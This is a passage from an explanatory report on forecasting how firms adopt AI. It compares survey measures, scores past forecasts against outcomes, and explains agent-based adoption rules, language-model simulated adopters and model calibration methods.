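A yes-or-no measure puts a law firm that drafts every contract with AI in the same category as one where a partner tried a chatbot once. Measures of how often or how long people use AI distinguish the two. In the worker survey, 41% had used generative AI at work, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. More than two thirds of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI regularly, yet executives' use averaged 1.5 hours a week.

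Spending varies far more than hours. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) found that the median firm spent 11.38 dollars per employee a month on AI, the top tenth 611 dollars and the top hundredth about 7,450 dollars. The heaviest spenders paid roughly 650 times as much per employee as the median firm, yet each counts as one adopter. Ramp has since shifted the focus of its index from adoption to spending per employee, explaining that the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%". That claim is hard to reconcile with its own figure of 55.9% three months later, but the shift makes sense because a model that forecasts only the number of users would miss most of the growth in demand if existing users kept increasing their spending.

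It is also unclear whose use makes a firm an adopter. In the Census supplement, 23% of firms had workers who used AI in their tasks, while 18% used it in a business function. Either kind of use can occur without the other. A simulation in which the manager decides for the whole firm leaves out workers who use AI when their firm has not adopted it.

"AI" covers technologies that spread in different ways. Generative AI often needs little more than a cheap subscription, whereas machine learning usually requires data systems and specialists. In *Who Adopts AI?*, Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026) linked surveys of Danish firms to official records of their employees. Firms with many university graduates in science and engineering were more likely to adopt machine learning and similar technologies, while those with many graduates in other subjects were more likely to adopt generative AI. A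 single rule fitted to total AI adoption may describe neither group of firms well.

Abandonment is even harder to see. If the share of firms using AI rises from 18% to 21%, three firms in every hundred may have started and none stopped, or eight may have started and five stopped. Many more firms give up AI in the second case, but a yes-or-no series looks the same in both. The shares of individual vendors can also change a lot while the total barely moves. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reports that in April 2026 the share of businesses paying OpenAI fell by 2.9 points in a month and the share paying Anthropic rose by 3.8, while the share paying for any AI rose by only 0.2.

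The Bass equation assumes that adopters never stop, so adoption can only rise. The Census Bureau asks about AI use in the last two weeks, so the share of firms reporting it can fall. Among firms with at least 250 employees, it fell from around 14% to 12% in the summer of 2025, under the old wording. ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* treated the fall as a possible sign of retreat. By October 2026, about 41% of these firms reported using AI. The broader question accounts for part of the increase, but the share had also risen by about ten points since February, when the broader wording was already in use. The totals don't show whether some large firms gave up AI in 2025. The Bureau surveys the same firm four or five times a year, so it could in principle count the firms that stop, which modellers would need to simulate abandonment.

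### One model, one measure

A forecaster can't reliably calibrate a model to one measure of adoption and convert the result into another, because the ratio between measures isn't stable. When the Census Bureau broadened its question, the measured share rose to about 2.6 times its old level in manufacturing but to only 1.5 times in professional services, according to Allen's figures. Ramp's estimate was 2.7 times the Census figure in March 2026 and about 2.3 times in September, and Ramp revised its method in between.

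The choice of measure also changes what a model predicts, even if nothing else about it changes. Take the Bass equation with the illustrative values used earlier, p = 0.03 and q = 0.4, and assume that every firm will eventually adopt. New adoption then peaks when 46% of firms have adopted. A modeller who starts from the Census figure gets

(1 − 0.18) × (0.03 + 0.4 × 0.18) = 0.084

or 8.4 percentage points of new adoption in the first year, at the initial rate. Starting from the American executives' 78% gives

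(1 − 0.78) × (0.03 + 0.4 × 0.78) = 0.075

or 7.5 points. The two rates are close, but in the first case adoption is about to speed up and in the second it is already slowing down. Both describe the same country in the same winter.

Ramp and the Census Bureau measure adoption differently, so a later Ramp figure of, say, 65% could not refute a forecast that 35% of firms would answer yes to the Census Bureau. It also could not confirm a forecast that 65% would answer yes.

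### How past forecasts did on their own measures

The forecasts with the best record so far come from firms. The Census Bureau asks each firm whether it expects to use AI in the next six months. Adding up the answers gives a forecast that doesn't require a theory of why firms adopt AI.

Allen reports that at the start of 2025 about 9% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and that actual use by the end of June was in line with that. The share of firms using AI at the end of 2024 was 6.3%, so a forecast of no change would have missed by about three percentage points.

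The next test used the broader question. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 22% of firms expected to be using AI within six months. Kent Applied's table puts actual use at 20.6% in late May and 21.8% in late July, and the six results from mid-May to late July average 21.1%. The firms' forecast was about one point too high, whereas a forecast that adoption would stay at 18% would have been about three points too low. Part of the firms' error may come from the different periods the questions cover. A firm that used AI only once, in the spring, would have met its expectation for "the next six months" but would not count as a user in a survey about the last two weeks of July.

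After that, firms' forecasts went from too high to too low. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20% and 23% of firms expected to use AI within six months in the surveys from December 2025 to early May 2026. The last of those six-month periods ended around the beginning of November, when the share was 25.0%, two points above even the highest expectation. Firms seem to have expected growth to continue at roughly the pace they had already seen, but it sped up.

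In all three cases, the firms' forecasts were more accurate than a forecast of no change. This is a modest achievement over six months, and the three tests are not independent because they cover the same technology and many of the same firms.

Visitors to Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, answered *What will be the overall artificial intelligence (AI) model adoption rate* by giving a probability for each of 11 ranges for Ramp's April 2026 figure. In early February the crowd gave 31% to the range from 45% to 50%, and 25% to the range from 50% to 55%. Ramp's first published figure was 50.6%, just above the range the crowd thought most likely. If one spreads the probability evenly within each range, the crowd's median forecast was about 49.4%, which was 1.2 points too low.

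Simple rules provide a benchmark here too. Ramp had reported 46.6% in January, so a forecast of no change would have missed by four points. Extending a straight line from 40.1% in April 2025 through the January figure gives between 49% and 50%, about as good as the crowd's forecast. The crowd had to overcome some pessimism, since growth was described in the question's introduction as having stalled in late 2025. A month earlier, the crowd had given the correct range only a 17% chance.

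The question also specified that the data "as first reported" would decide the outcome, which turned out to be a sensible precaution. The first figures for April, available in May, showed that Anthropic had passed OpenAI, by 34.4% of businesses to 32.3%. In June Ramp introduced its new method and reported that Anthropic had risen by 2.5 points to 41%, while OpenAI had slipped by 0.1 points to 39.5%. If those changes compare like with like, the revised April figures are 38.5% for Anthropic and 39.6% for OpenAI, and Anthropic had not yet passed OpenAI. The revision would then have made a correct forecast that Anthropic would pass OpenAI in April look wrong.

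The European Commission warned in its *Second report on the State of the Digital Decade* (July 2024) that only 17% of European businesses would use AI by 2030 under current trends. Eurostat's figures then available were 7.7% for 2021 and 8.1% for 2023. A straight line through them reaches less than 10% in 2030, so the Commission had evidently allowed for some acceleration. Adoption rose faster still, to 13.5% in 2024 and past 17% by 2025, five years early. The eighth technology on Eurostat's list may have added something to the 2025 figure, but it cannot explain the 2024 rise. The projection is hard to call false, because it was conditional on a trend that did not continue, but it was of little use for planning because that condition failed almost at once.

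McKinsey's best-known forecast can't be checked until 2030. In *Notes from the AI Frontier* (2018), the McKinsey Global Institute simulated the spread of AI across the world economy and found that about 70% of companies might adopt at least one of five types of AI by that year: computer vision, natural language, virtual assistants, robotic process automation and advanced machine learning. In the same simulation, fewer than half of companies would have fully absorbed all five.

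Whether this forecast has come true depends almost entirely on the measure of adoption. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Business Boom Includes Performance Woes, Stanford Index Shows* (2026), Stanford University's AI Index put the share of organisations using AI at 88% in 2025, ten percentage points more than in 2024. By that measure, the world passed 70% at least six years early. By the Census Bureau's measure, the United States is not much more than a third of the way there. Neither figure is a fair test, because the first relies on surveys with many large organisations and the second covers only one country. McKinsey's forecast was about companies worldwide, and no statistical agency counts AI use across all of them.

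| Forecast | Made | Method | Forecast for | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, old question | Start of 2025 | Firms' own expectations | End of June 2025 | About 9% | In line |
| Census, broader question | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | Firms' own expectations | May to July 2026 | 22% | 20.6% to 21.8% |
| Census, broader question | Up to early May 2026 | Firms' own expectations | By early Nov 2026 | At most 23% | 25.0% |
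| Good Judgment Open | Early Feb 2026 | Crowd's probabilities | April 2026 | Median about 49% | 50.6% |
| European Commission | July 2024 | Projection of current trends | 2030 | 17% | 20% by 2025 |
| McKinsey | 2018 | Economic simulation | 2030 | About 70% | Not due |

Other predictions are too vague to include in the table. In June 2025, analysts at the bank UBS expected AI adoption to cross 10% "soon", according to ITPro. The old Census measure reached about 10% late that year, but because "soon" sets no deadline, the analysts could also have claimed success if it had taken another year.

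None of the forecasts in the table came from an agent-based model. McKinsey ran a simulation but did not describe it as agent-based. Wang and colleagues used an extended Bass model to project adoption by 50% of organisations by 2029, and that date has not yet arrived. The agent-based studies by Yuan and colleagues and by Almirall and colleagues compare scenarios without giving a year or survey to check them against. There is therefore no evidence yet on how accurately agent-based models forecast AI adoption.

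A modeller who wants a forecast to be testable would have to specify in advance exactly what it predicts and how it will be checked. The forecast might give a range for the share of American employer businesses, each counted equally, that answer yes to the Census Bureau's AI question in the last survey of 2027, using the October 2026 wording and the first published figure. The Bureau has changed the question twice in a year, so the modeller should also state what happens to the forecast if it does so again.

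## Writing the rule by which simulated people and firms adopt

After choosing a measure of adoption, a modeller writes the rule that decides when each simulated person or firm adopts. Two models with the same number of firms using AI today can forecast different numbers for next year because their rules differ. If firms adopt when AI is worth its cost, adoption stops growing when the cost stops falling. If firms copy each other, adoption can keep growing while the cost stays constant, or stall while the cost falls.

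### Weighing benefit against cost

In the simplest rule, a firm adopts when it expects to gain more than it pays:

adopt if b > c

Here b is what AI would be worth to the firm in a year, and c is what it would cost, including the subscription and staff time. A modeller who can't observe all of a firm's reasons can put b − c into a logit rule, so that firms with more to gain are more likely to adopt but not certain to.

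Suppose AI would be worth $10,000 a year to the average firm. Gains follow a bell curve, with about two thirds of firms gaining between $7,000 and $13,000. The cost starts at $16,000 and falls by $2,000 a year.

| Year | Annual cost | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16,000 | 2% |
| 2 | $14,000 | 9% |
| 3 | $12,000 | 25% |
| 4 | $10,000 | 50% |
| 5 | $8,000 | 75% |
| 6 | $6,000 | 91% |
| 7 | $4,000 | 98% |

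Adoption in the example follows an S-shaped curve, although no firm responds to what the others do. In the sociologist Everett Rogers's theory, which Langrené and colleagues summarise, the S-shape comes from leaders and followers. The example shows that a falling price and differences between firms can also produce it, so an S-shaped curve in the data is not evidence of imitation.

The rule needs data on how the gains vary among firms, because with only the average, every firm would adopt in the same year. Such data are scarce, since many firms don't know what AI is worth to them until they have tried it. The rule already covers abandonment. If the cost went back up to 12,000 dollars, the share of firms using AI would return to 25%, unless firms had already paid most of the cost to set AI up.

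### Waiting for enough peers

Under a threshold rule, a firm adopts once enough of the firms it watches have done so:

adopt if a ≥ θ

where a is the share of those firms that already use AI and θ is the firm's threshold. A firm with a threshold of 0.3 waits until three in ten have adopted.

A threshold may look like a fixed trait, such as caution, but it also depends on the product. Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, use a formula that derives it from the attractiveness of the options:

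θ = (U₀ − U) / γ

U₀ is the attractiveness of changing nothing, and U is the attractiveness of the product when nobody else uses it. The product gains γ points as the share of a person's contacts who use it rises from none to all. If changing nothing is worth 3 points, the product is worth 2 and γ is 2, the threshold is 0.5, so the person adopts once half of their contacts have. A person with a threshold at or below zero adopts even if no contacts have, and a person with a threshold above 1 never adopts. In the example, a price cut that raises the product to 2.6 points lowers the threshold to 0.2, so thresholds measured at today's prices will be wrong once prices change.

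The rule needs an adoption threshold for each agent and a map of who watches whom. Feng and colleagues took their thresholds from experiments in which people chose among hypothetical products with different features and numbers of users. For firms, the modeller also needs to know what managers believe about their peers, since managers can react only to adoption they know of or guess at. The UCLA Anderson Review describes an experiment in late 2025 that asked 3,300 European firms to estimate how many firms of the same sector, size and country had taken up AI.

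Threshold rules can produce very different outcomes from almost identical populations. Take ten firms that all watch each other. Firm 1 adopts regardless of what the others do. Firm 2 adopts once one other firm has, firm 3 once two have, and so on up to firm 10, which waits for the other nine. Firm 1's adoption triggers firm 2's, those two trigger firm 3's, and the chain continues until all ten have adopted.

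If firm 2 waits for two adopters instead of one, firm 1 still adopts, but nobody follows because every other firm is waiting for at least two. Adoption ends at 10% instead of 100%, although the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 firms to 4.6, a difference that a survey could hardly detect. A chance event could bring adoption back to 100%. If any one of the nine remaining firms received AI for free, there would be two adopters, and the other firms would follow in turn.

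Almirall and colleagues credit the sociologist Mark Granovetter with showing in 1978 that collective behaviour depends on how thresholds are distributed. A single firm rarely decides the outcome in a large population, but the distribution still matters in their simulation of 1,000 firms. When every firm had a threshold of 0.70, adoption took off in 20% of runs. When thresholds varied more widely around the same average, it took off in 99% of runs, because some firms were ready to adopt early. A modest reduction in every firm's threshold raised the figure only to 36%, though larger reductions worked as well as a wider spread. A modeller who knows only the average threshold therefore can't predict how often adoption will take off.

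Almirall and colleagues also compared three adoption rules over 100 rounds, starting with 1% of firms digital. When each firm had a fixed chance of going digital in every round, adoption rose slowly to 50%. When firms based the decision on the share of all their neighbours that were digital, adoption stayed at about 1%. When they considered only neighbours that were outperforming them, adoption typically reached 90%, and it took off rapidly in 99% of runs. Almirall and colleagues conclude that, in their model, digital technology spreads because visibly successful firms use it, and that being common is not enough for it to spread.

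Part of this contrast arises because each firm had only four neighbours on average. With a threshold of 0.70, a firm that counts all four needs three of them to be digital. A firm that counts only the neighbours outperforming it may have just one to count, and if that one is digital, the share is 100%. When Almirall and colleagues required at least two successful digital neighbours, adoption never took off in this setting. It could take off when firms watched more neighbours and more firms were digital at the start. Under the original rule, adoption also failed to take off once firms watched 100 or more others.

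The reward for going digital was also very large. Digital firms grew by an average of 150% a round and the others by 15%. When digital firms grew only twice as fast as the others, the cascades disappeared. Few firms can expect a tenfold advantage in growth from an AI subscription, so the result may not carry over to ordinary uses of AI.

### Copying at a rate

A third rule is the agent-based form of the Bass equation, in which a firm's probability of adopting rises with the share of firms it sees that have adopted. Unlike under a threshold rule, every adopter has some influence, so adoption can be slow but can't stop before it reaches its ceiling. In the ten-firm example, firm 1 would eventually persuade another firm to adopt.

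The basic version needs only a record of total adoption over time and an estimate of the ceiling. A version with a network also needs data on which firms are connected, which exist for some countries. *Toward a new AI winter?* cites a study by Dahlke and colleagues that used data on more than 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland to examine how AI and other digital technologies spread.

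The AI adoption forecast with the clearest dates so far comes from an extended Bass model by Wang and colleagues, from the French research centre GREDEG. In their simulation, the share of organisations that have adopted AI rises from 50% in 2029 to 74% by 2033. The model divides individuals and organisations into types and calculates how adoption spreads within and between those types, so it is not agent-based. Barriers to adoption can fall over time, and adoption can raise productivity, which encourages more adoption.

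The slowest type of firm in the simulation reaches 50% adoption 5.2 years after the fastest. In Wang and colleagues' survey data, the gap between large and small firms is about 6 years. This is a sensible check, but they could already see those differences in the data, so the match is only weak evidence that their dates are right. Their two dates also imply that the share of organisations without AI would fall from 50% to 26% in four years, which means that about 15% of the remaining ones would adopt each year. If adoption were much slower than that in the early 2030s, the model would be wrong even if it had been right about 2029.

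### When history decides the outcome

Simulated people can also copy others based on how well those others are doing. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026), each person works either alone or with AI. From time to time, they compare results with someone else and copy that person's way of working with a probability set by a logit rule. They also occasionally switch at random.

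With the values that Frigerio and colleagues use for their main illustration, the two ways of working pay

alone: s

with AI: b − 0.25x

where s is the person's own skill, b is the basic benefit of AI, and x is the share of people using it. The benefit shrinks as x grows because work done with AI becomes less original when everyone uses it. Skill rises towards 1 in people who work alone and falls towards 0 in people who use AI.

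Let b be 0.6. If nobody uses AI, everyone has a skill of 1, so working alone yields 1 and using AI yields 0.6. If everyone uses AI, skills have fallen to 0, so working alone yields nothing and using AI yields 0.35. In both cases, nobody gains by switching. The same people with the same technology can therefore settle at almost no adoption or almost full adoption depending on where they start, which is known as path dependence.

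Frigerio and colleagues first solved a simplified version of their model in which everyone's skill equals the average. As the benefit of AI, b, slowly rises, adoption stays low until b reaches about 0.925 and then jumps. People go back to working alone only when b falls to about 0.325. A forecaster who extended the slow early trend would therefore miss the jump. Fitting a single curve relating benefit to adoption would also fail, because the same b can produce low or high adoption depending on whether it rose or fell to that level.

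They then simulated 4,000 people, each with their own skill. When skills changed about as fast as people changed their way of working, the range of benefits with two stable outcomes shrank from 0.33–0.92 to about 0.79–0.96. High adoption was therefore no longer stable at a benefit of 0.6. The simplified version uses only average skill, so a person who works without AI loses skill whenever other people adopt it. In the simulation, people who keep working without AI stay skilled and have less reason to switch. This change in the result is a better argument for an agent-based model than the added detail.

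The simulation closely matched a more detailed set of formulas that allowed for the differences in skill. This confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that people behave this way. Frigerio and colleagues note that experiments have found that people performed worse without AI after using it, but only over short periods, so lasting loss of skill remains an assumption.

### Moving between stages and giving up

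Firms often plan or test AI before they use it, and some later stop. A staged rule gives each firm a probability of moving from its current stage to another. Suppose that each year a share u of non-users start planning, a share v of planners become users, and a share w of users give up and return to being non-users. In the long run, as many firms enter each stage as leave it, and the share of users settles at

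A = 1 / (1 + w/u + w/v)

If u is 25%, v is 50% and w is 5%, about 77% of firms use AI in the long run. Doubling u alone, the rate at which firms start planning, raises this to 83%. Halving w alone, the rate at which they give up, raises it to 87%. Halving w has the larger effect because w appears in both fractions and u in only one. Adoption can again follow an S-shaped path without any imitation. If few firms are planning at the start, adoption rises slowly, speeds up as the number of firms planning grows, and then levels off.

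The University of Economics in Bratislava's *Beyond the Hype* summarises a model of this kind for 816 Slovak firms. The model sorts the firms into non-adopters, planners that are preparing or testing AI for use within three years, and adopters. If 5% of adopters stop using AI each year, adoption levels off between 72% and 88%, depending on the economic scenario. In the optimistic scenario, adoption rises from 68% to more than 80% in one year.

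The long-run level depends heavily on the rate of abandonment, which the Slovak researchers took from European data. If the rate in the example above were 10% instead of 5%, long-run adoption would be 62.5% instead of 77%. Repeated surveys of the same firms would show how many firms planning to adopt AI do so and how many users stop. But the results would describe only the period surveyed, and firms may abandon a poor early product more quickly than a better, later one.

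Letting simulated firms abandon a technology doesn't always reduce adoption much. In Almirall and colleagues' model, adoption took off in 55% of runs when digital firms could go back, compared with 47% when going digital was permanent.

### Forecasts and demonstrations

The GREDEG and Slovak models use data on AI adoption to estimate how many organisations will use AI. Both forecasts are conditional because they assume scenarios or rates of change. The Slovak model gives no date for its long-run range. The other models show what could happen if certain assumptions held, and Almirall and colleagues say theirs is not a forecasting model.

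The boom-and-bust model in *Toward a new AI winter?*, by Roman and Bertolotti (2025), is also a demonstration. It consists of equations for ten technologies, each linked to five others on average, and contains no people or firms. Every technology has a supply, a demand, a level of investment and a market size. Investment grows when supply meets demand, and more investment increases supply. Supply then uses up demand, which recovers over time. Strong demand for one technology also enlarges the markets of those linked to it.

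When these links are weak, the markets settle down. When Roman and Bertolotti made them five times as strong, irregular booms and busts appeared, and demand eventually collapsed. Two runs that started with almost the same demand soon diverged. If the market for AI worked like this, nobody could forecast demand far ahead, even with the right equations. But Roman and Bertolotti chose the model's values to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, and their evidence for the booms and busts is that they resemble past trading in NFTs, a type of digital collectible. The model gives a reason to consider a collapse in demand for AI, but it doesn't show how likely that is.

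| Model | What it simulates | Data on AI adoption | Result | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Types of individuals and organisations | Surveys in 45 countries | 50% of organisations by 2029, 74% by 2033 | Conditional forecast |
| University of Economics in Bratislava | Firms in three stages | Survey of 816 Slovak firms | 72% to 88% in the long run | Conditional forecast |
| Almirall and colleagues | 1,000 firms | None | Rapid takeoff when firms copy successful neighbours | Demonstration |
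| Frigerio and colleagues | 4,000 people | None | Two stable outcomes | Demonstration |
| Roman and Bertolotti | Ten linked technologies | None | Stability, or booms and busts | Demonstration |

A demonstration can still help a forecaster decide what to measure. The results of Almirall and colleagues, for example, are a reason to measure how much thresholds vary among firms. Their 99% is not an estimate of the probability that AI will spread through a real industry, because they set their model close to the point where cascades begin, so that differences between the rules would be easy to see.

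### Language models as simulated adopters

Instead of writing a rule, a modeller can ask a language model what each firm would do, as Yuan and colleagues did. This is attractive mainly because a language model can respond to circumstances that nobody has written a formula for, such as a failed negotiation or an accident at a competitor. It can also give reasons. In *Can LLMs Simulate Economic Agents?* (2026), simulated manufacturers mentioned 97 factors in their decisions, including the fear of disrupting production, which standard economic models leave out. Modellers can use such answers to help decide what to ask real managers.

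Some evidence suggests that language models' answers also resemble human ones. Feng and colleagues found that language models and people had broadly similar preferences among product features. If companies begin to let AI agents choose their software, a language model in the simulation would represent a real decision-maker of the same kind.

The manufacturing study also shows how fragile the results can be. It used GPT models to play 30 firms, which decided in each of five rounds whether to buy an AI system that inspects products by camera. The price fell from round to round, and the probability of adoption rose by about 13 percentage points each time, as expected. But larger firms were no more likely to adopt than smaller ones. *The Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence Across Firms* (Garbers and Gregory, 2026) found that AI adoption in Europe is concentrated among larger and younger firms.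 A simulation of 30 firms could easily fail to detect a modest effect of firm size, but not one as strong as real surveys tend to show.

The prompt's description of the decision-maker affected adoption far more than the size of the firm did. All the firms had adopted by the fourth round when the prompt described rational optimisers, but none ever adopted when it described risk-averse owners. The modeller therefore has to justify the wording of the prompt with data, as with any other parameter, such as a threshold or an imitation rate.

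To test how much the choice of decision-maker matters in their insurance simulation, Yuan and colleagues replaced the language model with written formulas and random draws, and kept the firms, vendors and accidents the same. With insurance available, 75.84% of firms used AI at the end of the simulation, compared with 84.38% when the language model decided. The share of firms with insurance fell from 82.14% to 41.42%. Changing the decision-maker altered adoption by 8.5 percentage points, almost as much as the 9.4 points they attribute to insurance. They had no data from a real insurance market of this kind to show which version was more accurate.

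The language model does not decide alone in the main version either. It answers yes or no and gives a score between 0 and 1 for how ready the firm is. The program accepts a yes only if the score passes a threshold, which a handwritten formula sets between 0.55 and 0.935. The threshold tends to fall as time passes and as more of the firm's neighbours adopt, so part of the S-shaped curve that Yuan and colleagues report as a sign of realism comes from the formula.

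Most of the imitation also seems to come from the formula. In the analysis by Yuan and colleagues, going from no neighbours with AI to all of them raised the language model's score by only 0.013 to 0.027, whereas a single term in the formula can lower the adoption threshold by 0.092. The formula also counts neighbours' adoption at 80% of its true level in the market without insurance, and at between 83% and 100% in the market with it. Some of the effect of insurance on adoption is therefore an assumption of the model, and the published comparison doesn't show how much.

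A simulation that left the decision entirely to a language model would face a different problem, which Feng and colleagues measured. They used two existing experiments, one in which people chose an energy policy to support and one in which people chose a messaging app to switch to. In each task, people saw several options that differed in their features and in their support among peers, and they could reject them all. Feng and colleagues gave the same kinds of task to five language models, telling the model each time to answer as a person with a given participant's age, education and income. They then estimated thresholds for 277 people in the first experiment and 284 in the second, and for their simulated counterparts.

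All five models had lower thresholds than people in both experiments. Human thresholds clustered near the two extremes, so many people would adopt almost at once and many almost never. The models' thresholds were mostly low, so the simulations had too few people who hold out. One reason is that the models gave more weight to what others did. In the energy experiment, peer support accounted for 13% of the total importance people gave to the features, compared with 51% for GPT-3.5 and 30% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5 mini was an exception at 12%, although it still responded more strongly than people to each additional supporter. The gap remained when Feng and colleagues shortened the background description or shuffled the options within each task.

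To see how the gap affects a forecast, they simulated the spread of the policies and apps through 18 real friendship networks from American schools. When thresholds from GPT-3.5 replaced those of 20% of the people, average support for the energy policies was 1.14 times as high as with human thresholds alone, and 2.22 times as many people switched to a new messaging app. Adoption rose further as the share of language models increased, so a forecast that uses them for everyone is likely to be too high.

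A forecaster can't just divide the result by a correction factor, because the factor differed greatly between policies and apps, and nobody has measured it for firms buying AI. None of the five models is among today's strongest, and newer ones may behave differently. The human thresholds are also imperfect, since they come from hypothetical choices. A better approach is to give real managers and the language model the same choices, compare their thresholds, and correct the model's before running the simulation. Small errors in the thresholds can greatly change the forecast. In the ten-firm example, if the language model had firm 2 wait for one adopter instead of two, the forecast would rise from 10% to 100%.

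## Calibrating the model, and how a good fit misleads

An adoption rule has parameters that nobody can observe directly, such as how strongly firms imitate each other. The modeller finds values for them by calibration, which means running the model repeatedly and adjusting the parameters until its output is close to a chosen set of observed figures, called targets. For AI adoption, the targets would usually come from a survey of firms. A model that matches its targets may still forecast badly, because very different parameter values can often produce the same figures.

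### Adjusting option constants

Travel planners have a simple routine for option constants, which the Atlanta Regional Commission's *Activity Based Model Calibration* (2015) describes. For each option they calculate

adjustment = ln(observed share / predicted share)

where ln is the natural logarithm. They then subtract the adjustment of one baseline option from all the adjustments, add the results to the constants and run the model again.

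In the earlier example of the bus and the car, the model predicted that 67% would take the bus, but only 20% did in the survey. The adjustment is −1.21 for the bus and 0.88 for the car. With the car as the baseline, the constant for the bus changes by −2.09. Planners typically apply only half of each adjustment, because full adjustments can make the results swing back and forth. The predicted bus share then falls from 67% to 42%, 30% and 24% over the first three rounds and continues towards 20%.

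When the model fits poorly, the Commission looks for the cause before it changes a constant. Sometimes the cause has been a software bug. The Commission also avoids constants for particular places. An earlier version of its model needed one for people who both live and work in Fulton County, but the planners could drop it once they matched workers to jobs by occupation. In the newer version, the average commute was 13.3 miles, compared with 12.0 in the survey. The planners attributed the gap to people who work from home, whom the model doesn't represent, and did not use a constant to lower the average.

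### Simulated moments

Agent-based models rarely have a formula for how far to move each parameter. The strength of imitation, for example, affects total adoption only through thousands of simulated decisions. The method of simulated moments therefore works by trial. A moment is a summary figure, such as an average or a measure of spread. The modeller picks a set of parameter values, runs the model many times, averages the results and calculates their distance from the data:

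distance = w₁(s₁ − d₁)² + w₂(s₂ − d₂)² + …

Here s₁ is the first simulated figure, d₁ is the observed one, and w₁ is the weight the modeller gives to that target. The modeller then tries other parameter values and keeps the set that gives the smallest distance.

The choice of weights can change which parameter set fits best. Suppose surveys found that 10% of firms used AI last year and 18% use it this year. Parameter set A produces 12% and 19%, and set B produces 10% and 22%. With equal weights, the distances are 5 for A and 16 for B, so A fits better. If the modeller gives last year's figure six times the weight, the distances are 25 and 16, and B fits better. Modellers often give more weight to the figures they know most precisely.

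The choice of calibration targets matters too. In *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation*, Hickert, Samaei and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on a short stretch of simulated motorway. One method, calibrated to vehicle counts, had the smallest error on counts but missed speeds by 18% on average. Another did almost as well on counts and missed speeds by only 5%. Similarly, a model calibrated to the number of firms using AI may be wrong about how much they spend on it.

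A search can take thousands of runs, so some modellers train a surrogate, a quick statistical model that predicts the distance without running the simulation. Habtemariam and Lee (2026), in *Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models*, used surrogates to screen candidate parameter sets and ran the simulation only for the more promising half. They compared 48 combinations of search method, surrogate and distance measure on two economic models. The best combination with a surrogate recovered the parameters with 20% less error than the best without one on the first model, and with 64% less on the second. Luck probably explains some of this, because 40 combinations had a surrogate and only eight did not. Overall, the surrogates mostly saved time without clearly improving accuracy. The distance measure affected the fit more than the search method or the surrogate did, and the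 best combination for one model was not the best for the other.

### Likelihood-free Bayesian methods

Bayesian methods produce a range of plausible parameter values instead of a single best set. The modeller starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each value before seeing the data, and ends with a posterior, which assigns a probability to each value given the data. Calculating the posterior normally requires the likelihood, a formula for how probable the observed data would be under given parameters. For complex agent-based models, the likelihood is usually unknown and hard to calculate, as *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) explains.

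Likelihood-free methods replace the formula with simulation. The simplest is rejection, which *No Free Lunch when Estimating Simulation Parameters* (2021) describes. The modeller draws parameter values at random from the prior, runs the model, records the summary figures, and repeats this many times. The modeller then keeps the runs closest to the real data, say the closest 10%, and the parameter values behind them form the posterior. For example, a modeller might run 5,000 simulations with adoption ceilings drawn from between 10% and 100%, and keep 500. If 450 of these have ceilings between 25% and 90%, the data barely narrow the range of plausible ceilings. The modeller can see this from the spread of the kept values, but would miss it by searching only for the single closest run.

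Rejection discards most of the runs, but neural posterior estimation uses them all to train a neural network. The network takes a simulated output and returns a probability distribution over the parameters that could have produced it. The modeller then gives the trained network the real data. In a sequential version, the modeller uses the first distribution to choose parameter values for the next batch of simulations, so that fewer runs use implausible values.

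Even so, the training runs can take a lot of computation. In *Simulation-Efficient Double-Flow Neural Posterior Estimation for Agent-Based Models*, Zhang, Li and Tang (2026) trained a second network to generate extra training data. On a small model of an asset market, this reduced the number of real simulation runs by up to 90% and still brought the posterior closer to the correct one than the standard method did. They could check this because that model's likelihood is simple enough to calculate. Needing fewer runs would help with a simulation like the one by Yuan and colleagues, in which firms' decisions require calls to a language model, but nobody has shown the same reduction for models of that kind.

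### What comparisons of the methods found

In *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods*, Platt (2019) found that Bayesian estimation consistently outperformed methods that minimise a distance. Platt also concluded that calibration methods need further development before they can deal conclusively with large models.

*No Free Lunch when Estimating Simulation Parameters* compared nine methods on 41 models, 21 of them agent-based. Each test ran a model with known parameter values, treated the output as if it were real data, and checked how well a method recovered the values. The comparison left out methods that search for the smallest distance, because testing them takes too many runs, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Platt's results.

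No method was best for every parameter. The most successful, a type of regression called a random forest, came first for 77 of the 226 parameters that at least one method could partly recover. Simple rejection came first for two. The study scored the methods from 0 (no better than guessing the average) to 1 (perfect). Switching from the median method to the best one raised the score by 0.23 on average, while running four times as many simulations raised it by only 0.04. A modeller should therefore try several methods on artificial data before increasing the number of simulations.

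The ranges need testing as well as the estimates. A 95% range should contain the true value 95% of the time, but for 85 parameters the ranges from one neural network method contained it less than 80% of the time. *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models* (2026) describes a way to detect this. The modeller repeats the test with many known values and records where each one ranks among samples from its posterior. Every rank should be equally common, and if the lowest and highest ranks occur too often, the ranges are too narrow.

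All of these tests assume that the model is correct. With real data it never quite is, and *Bayesian calibration of differentiable agent-based models* (2023) warns that neural methods can then perform worse. A narrow posterior means that only a small range of parameter values makes this model fit the data well, and the model may still have the wrong adoption rule.

### Different parameters that fit the same data

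In 10 of the 21 agent-based models in the *No Free Lunch* study, at least one parameter was almost impossible to recover by any method, even though the model itself had generated the data. In one of these, a model of the Anasazi, an ancient people of the American Southwest, the basic birth rate and the maximum age of fertility both affect population growth, so their effects can't be told apart from the population total alone. In another, a model of how bandwagons form inside organisations, one of the two parameters was unrecoverable, although the test generously assumed that the modeller could observe employees' adoption thresholds.

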